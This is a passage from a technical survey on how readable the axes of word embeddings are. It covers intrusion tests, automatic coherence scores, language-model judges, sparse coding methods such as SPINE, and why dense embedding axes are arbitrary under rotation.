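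So 20% is the highest possible baseline for GPT-3.5, and the true one is probably lower. GPT-3.5's scores imply that 11% of raw poles and 32% of ICA poles are clear if the baseline is 20%, or 24% and 42% if it is 5.8%. ICA has the higher share of clear poles either way, but the human and GPT percentages are not directly comparable. An experimenter can avoid this problem by measuring the baseline with questions built from random vectors, given to the same model under the same rule.

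### Scores that need no judge

Because judges cost time and money, researchers have proposed several scores that a program can calculate.

Topic coherence scores measure how often the top words occur together in a corpus. One of the best known, normalized PMI, divides the PMI of two words by its largest possible value:

NPMI(a, b) = PMI(a, b) / (−log P(a, b))

Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) runs from −1 for two words that never occur together to 1 for two that occur only together, and a list's score is the average over all pairs. The UMass score instead uses counts of the documents that contain both words. C_V gives each top word a vector of its NPMI values with all the top words, then averages the cosines between these vectors and their sum. When the list comes from an embedding, the counts should come from a corpus other than the training text. Skip-gram training fits dot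 products to PMI, so a score based on the training text would partly measure how well the embedding fit that text.

Coherence scores don't reliably agree with human judgments. In the study of philosophy articles, the topic model Top2Vec had the highest C_V scores (0.72 to 0.80), yet judges found only 69% of its intruders, the lowest share of any method. BERTopic had much lower C_V scores (0.52 to 0.62), but judges found 90% of its intruders, the highest share. Denley, Nicol and Chantler (2026), in *Similar but Not Redundant*, compared coherence scores with GPT-4o's success at finding intruders in two collections of patents and one of court cases. NPMI and C_V rose with GPT-4o's success on the laser patents, but on the court cases the correlations were negative or not significant. Only UMass correlated positively with GPT-4o's success on all three collections, at 0.56 to 0.66. Because GPT-4o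 did the judging, this is weaker evidence for UMass than agreement with people would be.

The distance ratio also uses an intruder word but doesn't need a judge. For each axis, a program divides the average distance between the intruder and the top words by the average distance among the top words themselves, then averages the results over all axes. In the six-word embedding from the previous section, suppose *wolf* and *lion* are the top words of axis 1 and *cheese* is the intruder. *Wolf* and *lion* are 0.14 apart, and *cheese* is on average 1.28 from them, so the ratio is about 9. Real embeddings have much lower ratios because distances in hundreds of dimensions differ less. Yamagiwa and colleagues found 1.04 for axes close to the original ones, 1.13 for PCA and 1.57 for ICA. They first put all the embeddings on a common scale, so the distance between any given pair of words was the same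 in each embedding and only the choice of top words differed.

The weakness of this ratio is that the distances come from the embedding under test. If a bad embedding places all rare words in one region, for instance, the top words can be close together and the ratio will still be high. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017) make this criticism in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* and propose comparing top words with human-made categories.

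Their dataset, SEMCAT, sorts 6,559 words into 110 categories, such as *cooking*, *metals* and *geography*, with 91 words in the average category. Let S_j be the words in category j and n_j their number. Let V_i⁺(λn_j) be the λn_j highest words on axis i. The score of the axis's positive pole for the category is

IS⁺(i, j) = 100 × |S_j ∩ V_i⁺(λn_j)| / n_j

The score is the percentage of a category's words that appear near the top of the axis. The number λ sets how far down to look, as a multiple of the category's size. With λ = 5 and a category of 91 words, the program checks the top 455 words, and if 20 of them belong to the category, the score is 22. The program scores the negative pole the same way. An axis's score is its highest across both poles and all categories, and an embedding's score is the average over its axes.

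Şenel and colleagues trained a GloVe model with 300 axes on Wikipedia and kept the 50,000 most common words. With λ = 5, the model scored 12.0 out of 100, while random vectors scored 5.1. Şenel and colleagues conclude that raw GloVe axes are close to the random baseline. This is fair given the scale, but 12.0 is more than double the random score, so the axes contain some trace of the categories.

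The random vectors show how much the search for a best match adds to the score. By chance, the top 455 of 50,000 words would contain fewer than one of a category's 91 members, for a score of about 0.9. But the program computes 220 scores, one for each pole against each of 110 categories, and keeps only the highest. Adding categories therefore raises the scores of both real and random vectors. With 30 categories instead of 110, GloVe scored 8.4 and random vectors 4.3. A category score means little without a random baseline computed from the same set of categories.

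The score can also miss themes that people would recognise. An axis for the surnames of people called David would match no category on a list of school subjects and animals. A narrow axis also scores poorly. If its top words are all types of ape, they cover only a small part of an *animals* category, even though a judge would find the intruder immediately.

### Language models as judges

Language models can also take the intrusion test, which avoids the need for a fixed set of categories. The best recent comparison with people comes from research on sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a language model's internal vectors as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) built questions from short excerpts of text instead of single words. Each question had four excerpts that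 activated a feature and one intruder that did not. They answered the questions themselves for 56 features and found 65% of the intruders. Claude Sonnet 3.5 answered the same kind of question, and its scores for the features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs.

That is about as high as can be expected, since two people's ratings of a smaller set of features had a correlation of 0.87. But the choice of model matters. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, found only 27% of the intruders, so anyone who relied on it would have concluded that most of the features were unreadable.

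If coherence means something that a person can recognise, a language model that knows far more than any person will also overstate it. Paulo and Belrose were reassured that people mostly scored higher than the language model, because this suggested that the model was not using patterns too intricate for people to see. In Musil and Mareček's experiment, however, GPT-4 found more intruders on ICA axes than people did, even under a stricter rule. It may have known more names and technical terms. People therefore still need to answer a sample of the questions to calibrate the model.

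Knowledge also varies among people. *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025), a study of how people interpret topics, includes one reader's notes on a list with *Hindi*, *Tamil*, *SemEval* and words such as *preprocessing*. ChatGPT labelled the list "Natural Language Processing Competition", which fits all of these words, but when the reader asked for an intruder, it named *Hindi*. A judge who must name an intruder will name one even if the list has none. The reader, who is from India, disagreed with this choice and remarked that someone who saw the two languages as outliers would interpret the topic differently.

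One way to test a model judge is to correlate its judgments with the average person's. *ProxAnn* (2025), which evaluates topics by having annotators match them to documents, also estimates the probability that a language model is at least as reliable as a human annotator. That probability is more relevant to an experimenter deciding whether to replace human annotators with a model.

### What a pass establishes

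When judges find the intruder, the top words share something that this intruder lacks, though what they share may be slight. If an experimenter hid *mango* in the jumbled list of Murphy and colleagues (*action*, *records*, *government*, *record*, *search*), many judges would find it because it is the only food. They would probably miss *opinion*. Testing several intruders from different axes gives a better idea of how specific the shared property is.

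The test also covers only a few words out of a vocabulary of thousands. Paulo and Belrose show how to extend it. They sorted each feature's excerpts into ten groups by how strongly each one activated the feature, and took all four genuine excerpts in a question from the same group. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower in the weakest group than in the strongest, but still well above chance. The same method would work for an embedding, using four words from around rank 1,000 instead of the top four.

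In a variant, all five excerpts activated the feature and the intruder differed only in activation strength. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak excerpt among the strongest ones 51% of the time, but a strong excerpt among weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is below chance. If activation measured how much of one property an excerpt had, the two tasks should be about equally hard.

An axis can even carry information about a category that never comes near either pole. Şenel and colleagues compared the values of each category's words on an axis with those of all other words, using a measure called the Bhattacharyya distance. For two bell-shaped distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it is

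¼ ln[ ¼(σ₁²/σ₂² + σ₂²/σ₁² + 2) ] + ¼ (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

The first term grows when the spreads differ and the second when the averages differ. On axis 133 of their GloVe model, words about cars average −0.08, close to the whole vocabulary's −0.04, but their standard deviation is 0.15, against 0.35 for the vocabulary. The distance is about 0.16, nearly all from the first term. The largest distance for any axis and category in the model is 0.63. The car words cluster in the middle of the axis, so neither a top-word list nor an intrusion test would reveal them.

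The test also does not show whether any program uses the axis. A classifier that separates complaints from other mail may give zero weight to an axis on which judges found every intruder, or a large weight to one on which they had to guess. Whether the classifier uses an axis can be checked by looking at its weights, or by changing the values on the axis and seeing whether its decisions change.

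## Sparse coding: vectors built to have readable axes

People who take the intrusion test on raw word2vec axes do only a little better than guessing. Some researchers responded by rewriting each word's vector to have zeros on most axes and positive values on a few, hoping that each axis would then stand for something a person could name. Their technique, sparse coding, describes every vector as a combination of a few directions from a learned dictionary.

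### A few positive properties

When psychologists ask people to list the properties of a concrete thing, the pooled list for each thing usually has about 10 to 20 entries, and lists for unrelated things overlap little. Murphy and colleagues used these lists as a guide for designing word vectors. Limbs are relevant to animals, wheels to vehicles and antennae to insects, and storing the fact that dogs have no wheels would waste memory. So they wanted vectors that record only positive facts, with enough axes to cover every subject but only a few in use for any one word.

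A table of PPMI values already has these qualities, but it has separate columns for related words, such as *car* and *automobile*. Sparse coding merges these columns, as SVD does, but is designed to keep each word's description short.

*Pear* shows the difference. Its strongest SVD axis had *action*, *records* and *government* near the top. Here are its five strongest axes in a sparse model by Murphy and colleagues:

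| Value for *pear* | Top words on the axis |
|---|---|
| 0.84 | raspberry, peach, pear, mango, melon |
| 0.25 | peaches, apricots, pears, cherries, blueberries |
| 0.10 | birch, fir, spruce, pine, elm |
| 0.08 | kreme, pillsbury, falafel, brownie, pretzel |
| 0.07 | patties, slices, cubes, tacos, wedges |

A reader could work out from these lists that a pear is a fruit, is connected with trees and is something people eat. But the axes represent categories and topics, not properties like "sweet" or "has a stalk". One of the five strongest axes for *motorbike* has *attorney*, *malpractice* and *lawyer* at the top, presumably because web pages about motorbikes often discuss accident claims. Murphy and colleagues concede that their model can't yet reproduce the property lists that people write. The psychology is a reason to want short, positive descriptions, but it doesn't determine what the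 axes will be about.

### What each part of the objective does

Sparse coding starts from an existing table of vectors. For each word i, with original vector xᵢ, it looks for a new vector aᵢ, and it also looks for one dictionary D that all the words share. The version that Murphy and colleagues used minimises

Σᵢ ( |xᵢ − aᵢD|² + λ Σⱼ |aᵢⱼ| )

under two restrictions: no aᵢⱼ may be negative, and no dictionary entry may be longer than 1. D has K entries, each of them a direction in the original space, and aᵢⱼ is the amount of entry j in word i. Each entry gives the new table one column, or axis. The top-word list for that axis has the words that contain the most of the entry.

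We can work out sparse codes by hand for the six-word embedding from the section on making lists. Suppose the dictionary has four entries, one for each end of the two original axes, and λ is 0.4. A word's best value for each entry is then its dot product with that entry minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative.

| | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
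| lion | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bread | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| cheese | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| truck | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| iron | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The term |xᵢ − aᵢD|² is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the combination of entries lies from the original vector. *Wolf* was (1.0, 0.1) and the new values rebuild it as (0.8, 0), so its error is 0.05. Without this term, the program could set every value to zero. The term also ties the new axes to the old embedding, which limits what the lists can contain. An axis of surnames is likely if the original embedding places surnames close together, but sparse coding can't separate two senses of a word if the original embedding doesn't.

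The term λ Σⱼ |aᵢⱼ| is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of a word's values. Adding it to the objective lowers large values a little and sets small ones to exactly zero. *Bread* had a value of 0.1 on the first original axis and came third in its list. In the sparse table its value there is zero, so the list ends after *wolf* and *lion*. A sparse axis therefore has a definite end, while on a dense axis the reader has to decide where a theme stops. In a real model the end may be far down the list. In the 1,000-axis model of Murphy and colleagues, the average axis has 1,818 words with non-zero values.

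The penalty also shapes the dictionary. If an entry points toward fruit, *pear*, *plum* and *mango* can each be described with one large value. With jumbled entries, each word would need several values, and the total penalty would be higher. The penalty therefore favors entries that point toward groups of similar words. This is a reason to expect readable axes, but it doesn't guarantee them, because the objective doesn't measure whether a person can name an axis.

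Xia and Zhu (2023), in *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation*, point out that when several candidates are highly correlated, the penalty tends to select one almost arbitrarily and ignore the rest. If a dictionary has two similar entries for fruit, *plum* may have a high value on the first and zero on the second. It would then be missing from the second entry's list, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the axis excludes plums.

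Because values can't be negative, each axis has only one pole. *Truck*, which was at the negative end of the animal axis, now has its own axis. The program also can't describe a word as a lot of one entry minus a lot of another, a description that could put the word at the top of a list whose theme it doesn't share.

Dictionary entries have a length limit because, with very long entries, the program could use tiny values and avoid most of the penalty. The limit does not directly affect the lists.

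The size of the dictionary, K, affects how broad the lists are. When Murphy and colleagues increased the number of axes from 50 to 1,000, the number of words with non-zero values on the average axis fell from 6,422 to 1,818. They suggest that when there are few axes, each has to represent several concepts. A dictionary with an entry for every word could produce lists of one word each, which would be perfectly readable but would no longer group words.

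The program alternates between finding the best values for a fixed dictionary and improving the dictionary with the values fixed. Each step is a convex problem, but optimizing both together is not, so different random starts can produce different dictionaries.

### Three tests with human judges

Murphy and colleagues applied sparse coding to 2,000 SVD columns, half from counts of which documents contain each word and half from counts of grammatical relations. They tested every axis of a sparse model and an SVD model, each with 300 axes. Each question showed five top words from an axis and one intruder, and the answer was decided by a majority of three paid crowd workers. The workers found 92% of the intruders on the sparse axes and 46% on the SVD axes, where chance would give 17%. After the same correction for guessing as before, about 91% of the sparse axes and 36% of the SVD axes are clear.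 Both kinds of model scored lower with 50 and with 1,000 axes, but the lowest sparse score, 72%, was well above the highest SVD score.

The lists differ as much as the scores do. The top words on two randomly chosen SVD axes are *well*, *long*, *if*, *year*, *watch*; and *plan*, *engine*, *e*, *rock*, *very*. On two axes from the 1,000-axis sparse model, they are *delhi*, *india*, *bombay*, *chennai*, *madras*; and *nosy*, *averse*, *leery*, *unsympathetic*, *snotty*. The SVD score of 46% is surprisingly high for such jumbled lists. Most of the top SVD words are very common, so judges may sometimes have picked out the intruder because it was rarer, without seeing any theme.

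Faruqui and colleagues showed that sparse coding also works on finished embeddings, without the counts behind them. They expanded GloVe and word2vec vectors from 300 axes to 3,000, an embedding whose training also used document-level context from 50 to 500, and an embedding based on several languages from 48 to 960. They chose the penalty and the number of axes by performance on a word-similarity test, requiring at least 90% of the values to be zero. The version they gave to judges allowed negative values.

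The intrusion test used the 25 highest-variance axes from each embedding, which made 100 five-word questions for the dense vectors and 100 for the sparse ones. Three judges answered all of them and on average found 57% of the intruders on dense axes and 71% on sparse axes. The paper's text describes these figures as agreement between judges, but its table lists them as accuracies and gives agreement separately, as 70% and 77%. With 100 questions for each type of vector, the 14-point gap is about two standard errors, so the sparse vectors' advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain.

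Faruqui and colleagues also printed top-word lists for the five axes with the highest variance in one dense embedding and in its sparse version. Here are four from each (the rows are not pairs):

| Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|
| combat, guard, honor, bow, trim, naval | fracture, breathing, wound, tissue, relief |
| 'll, could, faced, lacking, seriously, scored | relationships, connections, identity, relations |
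| due, positive, equal, focus, respect, better | naval, industrial, technological, marine |
| sergeant, comments, critics, she, videos | stadium, belt, championship, toll, ride, coach |

The sparse lists are better, though the last one seems to mix sport with travel. They all come from the 50-axis embedding, which had the lowest average score of the four on language tasks (61.9, against 68.1 to 78.0 for the others), so they are poor evidence of what GloVe or word2vec lists look like.

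These lists tested the prediction that if an axis is interpretable, "the top-ranking words for that dimension should display semantic or syntactic groupings". A jumbled list is therefore evidence that the axis isn't interpretable. But a coherent list doesn't show that the axis is interpretable. If the top five words are medical, the next fifty could still be about something else.

*SPINE* uses an autoencoder, a small neural network that converts a 300-axis GloVe or word2vec vector into 1,000 values between 0 and 1 and is trained to rebuild the original vector from them. Those 1,000 values are the word's new vector. *SPINE* replaces the L1 penalty with two others. The first penalises any axis whose average value over the vocabulary exceeds 0.15. The second adds z(1 − z) for every value z, which pushes values towards 0 or 1 because z(1 − z) is zero at those points and largest at 0.5.

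The reason for the change is that an L1 penalty depends only on the total, so it is the same whether half the words use one axis and the other half another, or all of them use one axis and leave the other empty. The limit on each axis's average distinguishes these cases. The drawback for word lists is that values can't exceed 1, so many words may tie for first place. An axis with an average of 0.15 over 15,000 words could have as many as 2,250 words at exactly 1, which would make the order of its top words meaningless.

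The researchers tested 300 randomly chosen axes of each sparse model and all 300 axes of GloVe and word2vec. Three crowd workers answered each five-word question, and the majority answer again counted. The workers identified 23% of the intruders for GloVe and 26% for word2vec, but 68% and 75% for the SPINE versions of the same embeddings. GloVe's score is within the range that guessing would produce. The method of Faruqui and colleagues, tested with 1,000 axes, scored only 28% on GloVe and 42% on word2vec.

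*SPINE* also prints lists for the axes where *internet* is strongest. One GloVe axis has *nhl*, *writer*, *writers*, *drama* and *soccer*, while a SPINE axis has *wireless*, *telephone*, *cellular*, *cable* and *broadband*. This comparison is unfair to GloVe because the researchers sorted words by absolute value, which mixes words from the two poles of a dense axis. SPINE's values are never negative, so its lists are unaffected. The intrusion test used ordinary sorting, so this problem doesn't affect its scores.

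SPINE did less well in French. Prouteau and colleagues trained it on news text with a vocabulary of 323,000 words, against 15,000 in the original study. Their students, who could also express doubt, found the intruder in 36% of tasks, but they were right 72% of the time when they chose a single word. Much of the drop may therefore come from the question format, but the larger vocabulary probably made the questions harder too.

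### Why the scores disagree

These studies probably did not measure the same thing, because dense axes scored 57% in one and about 25% in another, and the same sparse method scored 71% and then 28%. *Word Equations* tested both kinds of axis again, with randomly chosen axes and crowd workers. The last column below corrects each score for guessing.

| Study | Axes tested | Vectors | Intruders found | Clear axes (estimate) |
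|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | all 300 | SVD | 46% | 36% |
| | all 300 | sparse | 92% | 91% |
| Faruqui and colleagues | 25 with highest variance, from each of four embeddings | dense | 57% | 46% |
| | same selection | sparse | 71% | 64% |
| *SPINE* | all 300 | GloVe, word2vec | 23%, 26% | 4%, 8% |
| | 300 at random | Faruqui's method, 1,000 axes | 28%, 42% | 10%, 27% |
| | 300 at random | SPINE | 68%, 75% | 60%, 69% |
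| *Word Equations* | at random | FastText (dense) | 31% | 14% |
| | at random | Faruqui's method, 3,000 axes | 77% | 71% |

The 57% is unusually high for dense axes. FastText, an embedding method related to word2vec, scored 31%, the same figure Musil and Mareček found for raw word2vec axes.

The mix of embeddings doesn't explain the difference. Two of the four that Faruqui and colleagues used, GloVe and word2vec, are the same published vectors that *SPINE* tested. If those two had scored 23% and 26% again, the other two would have needed to average about 90% to bring the overall average to 57%. One of the other two is the 50-axis embedding with the jumbled lists above, so a score that high is hard to believe.

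The choice of axes is a more likely reason. Twenty-five axes are half of a 50-axis embedding but only a twelfth of GloVe, so choosing by variance could affect the results most for the embeddings on which the studies disagree. High-variance axes may have clearer themes than the rest. They may also reflect word frequency, as the first principal component often does, which could make the intruder easy to spot. The paper's example question doesn't seem to have this problem, since the intruder, *identity*, is an ordinary word like the other four, *naval*, *industrial*, *technological* and *marine*.

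The judges may also have contributed, since three people who answer every question may try harder on a weak list than crowd workers do. But the crowd workers can't have been careless in general, because they found most of the intruders on SPINE's axes. Testing random and high-variance axes of the same embedding with the same judges would show how much each factor matters.

Random axes and crowd workers can't be the main cause of the low scores for Faruqui's method in *SPINE*, because the method scored 77% in *Word Equations* with both. One remaining difference is that *SPINE* tuned its own method to maximise an automatic coherence score, while Faruqui and colleagues had tuned theirs for word similarity. That gave SPINE's method an advantage on a test of coherence.

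In *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain*, Samadi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2020) removed that advantage by tuning both Faruqui's method and SPINE for the similarity of the top words on each axis. They trained GloVe and skip-gram on medical articles and used each method to make 1,000-axis sparse versions. They then measured how well each axis matched one of 93 medical categories, using the same kind of score as Şenel and colleagues instead of judges. For GloVe, the original vectors scored 8.6, Faruqui's method 9.9 and SPINE 18.1. For skip-gram, the scores were 9.6, 12.3 and 16.7. SPINE still scored clearly higher, so tuning does not fully explain its better results.

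This makes the size of the dictionary the most likely explanation. Faruqui's method did well with 3,000 axes and badly with 1,000 in both *SPINE* and the medical study. *SPINE* cut the number of axes to match its own but kept the other recommended settings, which Faruqui and colleagues had chosen for 3,000. Still, *Word Equations* differs in other ways, including the original embedding and the filtering of words, so the evidence is indirect. *SPINE* establishes that its method gives clearer axes than Faruqui's when both are limited to 1,000, but the 28% figure does not show that the axes of Faruqui and colleagues are unreadable.

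Larger dictionaries don't always help, either. SPINE's axes became clearer when their number rose to 2,000 and less clear when it fell to 500, but those of Murphy and colleagues were clearest at 300. The right size probably depends on the input. Murphy and colleagues started with vectors of 2,000 columns, so using 300 axes compressed them, whereas making 1,000 axes from a 300-axis embedding expands it.

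### What sparse vectors cost

Sparse vectors are longer, and often less sparse than the name suggests. The sparse GloVe vectors of Faruqui and colleagues have zeros in 91% of their 3,000 positions, which leaves about 270 non-zero values per word. The original vectors had 300. A reader who wanted to describe a word by its axes would hardly have less to read, and certainly not the 10 to 20 properties that inspired the approach. Xia and Zhu put the share of zeros in SPINE's vectors at 85%, or about 150 non-zero values out of 1,000. In the 1,000-axis model of Murphy and colleagues the average is 51. (Their table gives 99.95% zeros for this model, but 51 values out of 1,000 means about 95%.)

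A stronger penalty leaves fewer non-zero values but discards more information. *Word Equations* measured this loss with a variant of sparse coding whose dictionary is fixed rather than learned. Most of the dictionary's entries are the vectors of 3,000 ordinary words, so each axis comes with a label. *Tornado*, for example, is 0.72 × *hurricane* + 0.28 × *typhoon* + 0.23 × *tractor* plus smaller terms and some grammatical ones. Accuracy on the analogy test was 88% with the original FastText vectors, 50% with sparse vectors that had 127 non-zero values per word, and 20% with those that had 20.

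Most of that fall comes from reconstruction error. Accuracy was only 33% with dense vectors rebuilt from the 20-value version, so the information was already missing from the sparse vectors. But analogies are a strict test, since an answer counts only if exactly the right word comes first. On judging whether film reviews were positive, the 20-value vectors reached 86.5% accuracy, slightly above FastText's 85.4%.

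In a version of the film-review classifier with less sparse vectors, the largest weights belong to axes labelled *dreadful* (−157), *horrible* (−153) and *fabulous* (+150). The first label that makes no obvious sense is *shall* (+74), but the axis's top words explain its weight. They are *henceforth*, *herein*, *hereafter*, *thereof* and *hereby*, so the axis seems to represent formal language, which is probably rare in angry reviews.

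Results on other tasks are mixed. Faruqui and colleagues found that sparse vectors beat the originals by an average of 4.2 points across seven tasks, none of which they had used for tuning. Replacing every positive value with 1 to make the vectors binary raised the gain to 4.8 points. But a classifier with 3,000 inputs has ten times as many weights as one with 300, so the improvement may not come from clearer axes. SPINE's vectors did better than GloVe on six of seven tasks but better than word2vec on only three. On word similarity they did worse than both, with the score falling from 68.4 to 62.8 for word2vec. In the medical study, classification accuracy hardly changed, but SPINE's skip-gram vectors agreed less with human ratings of similarity.

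Retraining can also produce different axes. Xia and Zhu trained SPINE twice and found that the top five axes from each run overlapped by only 7%. They don't explain how they matched the axes, and since the numbering can change between runs, comparing them by number would make the overlap look too low. Prouteau and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each word's nearest neighbours, which don't depend on numbering. Across ten SPINE models trained on the same text, usually more than 80% of the neighbours differed between models. For word2vec the figure was 38–50%, so some of the instability, but not all of it, comes from the dense vectors on which SPINE builds. Anyone who retrains SPINE therefore has to read and label its axes again.

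SPINE is also slow to train. Prouteau and colleagues needed about 36 hours of processor time to train it on a British corpus of 100 million words, compared with half an hour for word2vec. They suspected a quarter of the training would have been enough.

### From word senses to language models

A sparse vector can also help with words that have several meanings. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argue that the vector for *tie* is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors that its senses would have if each were a separate word:

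v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(clothing) + α₂ v(drawn match) + …

They derived this from a simple mathematical model of how text arises, in which each sense is weighted by its share of the word's occurrences. To test the prediction, they replaced two unrelated words with a single invented word throughout a corpus and trained a vector for it. Across ten such pairs, the trained and predicted vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9.

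The sum alone doesn't reveal the senses, because there are infinitely many ways to write one vector as a sum of others. Sparse coding narrows the choice by making all words share a dictionary. If *shoe*, *jacket* and *tie* all need a clothing direction, one entry can serve all three. Arora and colleagues used about 2,000 entries, which they call atoms of discourse, and allowed each word at most five, a hard limit in place of the L1 penalty. They allowed negative values, but most values came out positive, which is some evidence that the ban on negative values in other methods suits the data.

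They described each atom by the words whose vectors have the highest cosine with it. These lists show what lies near a direction, so they can differ from lists made by sorting a column of sparse values. For *tie*, the five atoms have these nearest words:

- *trousers*, *blouse*, *waistcoat*
- *season*, *teams*, *winning*
- *scoreline*, *goalless*, *equaliser*
- *wires*, *cables*, *wiring*
- *operatic*, *soprano*, *mezzo*

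The last is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues say that the last atom or two are often wrong. They also discarded about 100 atoms that seemed meaningless because very many words used them or no word was close to them. When they reran the method from different random starts, a large share of the atoms came back nearly unchanged, so instability like SPINE's is not inevitable in sparse coding.

Interpretability researchers now apply the same idea to the internal vectors of language models. The sparse autoencoders that Paulo and Belrose tested have the same basic design as SPINE. The usual justification is the superposition hypothesis, which Shi, Li and colleagues survey in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works because few features are active at once,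 but measuring along one feature's direction also picks up traces of others. Sparse methods try to identify the few features that produced a given vector.

Sparse autoencoders are useful but contested in 2026. Shi and colleagues find that, in particular settings, the features these autoencoders recover can help detect a concept, steer a model's behaviour or edit a network. They also review failures, such as splitting one feature of the network into several and giving different results with different random seeds. They note that directions close to their random starting points can score nearly as well as trained ones on several common tests.

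## Why the axes of a dense embedding are arbitrary

Sparse coding replaces the axes of a dense embedding instead of trying to read them, because neither the data nor the training objective determines those axes. For any table of word vectors that word2vec or GloVe might learn, infinitely many others do exactly as well on the objective, and their axes have different top-word lists. Statisticians call such axes non-identifiable.

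### What the training objective leaves open

The objective depends on the word matrix W and the context matrix C only through their dot products, which are the entries of WCᵀ. Let S be any invertible matrix, meaning one whose effect another matrix, S⁻¹, can undo. If we replace W with WS and C with C(S⁻¹)ᵀ, then

(WS)(C(S⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = WSS⁻¹Cᵀ = WCᵀ

Every dot product is the same as before, so the objective is too. GloVe's extra constants don't involve the axes.

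*Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) points out that this freedom goes well beyond rotation. Most people compare words by cosine, and in general only rotations and uniform changes of scale preserve cosines. With 300 axes, S has 90,000 free numbers. Rotations account for 44,850 of them and overall scale for one. The other 45,149 can change which words are neighbours without changing the objective.

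Mu, Yang and Zheng (2018), in *Revisiting Skip-Gram Negative Sampling Model With Rectification*, give an example with three words at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). One choice of S moves them to (0.75, 0.5), (0.5, 0.25) and (0.625, 0.375). The first two vectors were at right angles and now have a cosine of 0.99, yet the value of the objective does not change.

Rotating the axes and stretching them have opposite effects on neighbours and top-word lists:

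| Change to W, with C adjusted to match | Objective | Cosines between words | Top-word lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating the axes | same | same | usually different |
| Stretching each axis by its own factor | same | usually different | same |

(The lists here rank the raw values, before the rows are scaled to unit length.) Carrington and colleagues searched for the 300 stretch factors that made published word2vec vectors best match human ratings in a word-similarity test, and the rank correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.80. The increase shows how much cosines can vary among tables with the same value of the objective. Because they tuned and scored the factors on the same word pairs, it isn't evidence that the new vectors are better.

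A penalty on vector length prevents arbitrary stretching. Suppose that along some direction the word vectors have a total squared length of a² and the context vectors b². Stretching the word vectors by a factor s shrinks the context vectors by the same factor, so a penalty on both becomes a²s² + b²/s². This is smallest at a single value of s, where both terms equal ab. Rotation doesn't change any vector's length, so the penalty doesn't restrict it. Mu and colleagues proved more generally for word2vec that, with penalties on the squared lengths of both W and C, S must be orthogonal (provided no axis is redundant).

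In *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025) removed the rotations as well. They proved that fixing as many context vectors as there are axes is enough, as long as those vectors form an invertible matrix. In practice, they copied the fixed vectors from a model they had already trained, so the axes kept whatever orientation that model had.

Someone could instead choose a set of context words and fix the first one's vector at (1, 0, 0, …), the second's at (0, 1, 0, …) and so on. A word's value on axis 1 would then be its dot product with the first chosen context word's vector, much like an entry in a column of a count table. The axes would have labels again, but only because someone had picked the words. The cosines would also generally change.

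### A 45-degree turn

As an example of rotation, we can turn the axes of the six-word embedding from the section on making lists by 45 degrees. The first new axis is (axis 1 + axis 2)/√2, and the second is (axis 2 − axis 1)/√2.

| | axis 1 | axis 2 | new axis 1 | new axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.78 | −0.64 |
| lion | 0.9 | 0 | 0.64 | −0.64 |
| bread | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
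| cheese | 0 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| truck | −1.0 | 0 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| iron | 0 | −1.0 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

Axis 1, which used to start with *wolf* and *lion*, now starts with *wolf*, *bread*, *lion* and *cheese*, in that order. Axis 2 has *truck*, *bread* and *cheese* at one end and *iron*, *wolf* and *lion* at the other. Every cosine is unchanged, including 0.995 for *wolf* and *lion* and 0.198 for *wolf* and *bread*. A reader would prefer the old axes, but the training objective has the same value for both.

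In a large embedding, randomly oriented axes are very unlikely to line up with a theme. Suppose some direction in a 300-axis space separates fruit from everything else. Its cosine with a typical axis is about 1/√300, or 0.06, and its cosine with the closest axis is only about 0.18.

Some lists will still be coherent by luck. Similar words have similar values on every axis, whichever way the axes point, so when one word in a tight group is at the end of an axis, the others tend to be near it. By the estimate from Musil and Mareček's intrusion test, about 14% of raw word2vec poles are clear, but a randomly rotated copy might do just as well. Şenel and colleagues found that GloVe axes matched human categories better than random vectors did, but rotated GloVe vectors would probably beat random vectors too, because words have no meaningful neighbours in random vectors. To show that the original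 axes are special, a researcher has to compare them with a rotated copy of the same embedding.

### Training the same model twice

The algebra allows stretches as well as rotations, but retraining a model mostly rotates its embedding space. For a master's thesis, *Word Embeddings*, Rettenmeier (2020) trained word2vec 128 times on shuffled copies of the English Wikipedia. The orientation of the space differed from run to run, but the cosine similarity between *cat* and *dog* barely changed. In the first three runs it was 0.681, 0.684 and 0.678.

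A property of gradient descent, which trains word2vec, probably explains this. Singh (2026) notes in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that gradient descent with very small steps keeps WᵀW − CᵀC constant. If W and C both start near zero, this difference stays near zero, which keeps the word and context matrices balanced much as a length penalty would.

Fixing the random seed makes the axes repeatable but no less arbitrary. According to Rettenmeier, the randomness comes from the starting vectors, the order of the documents and the random skipping of common words, and replacing these with fixed choices would create "a false sense of reliability".

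Zobnin tested how retraining changes top-word lists. He trained two 100-axis fastText models on the Russian Wikipedia, both with default settings, and scaled all the vectors to unit length. For each axis, he combined the 50 highest and 50 lowest words into one set, because the two ends can swap places between runs. He then matched the axes of the two models, starting with the pair whose sets shared the most words and repeating this with the remaining axes.

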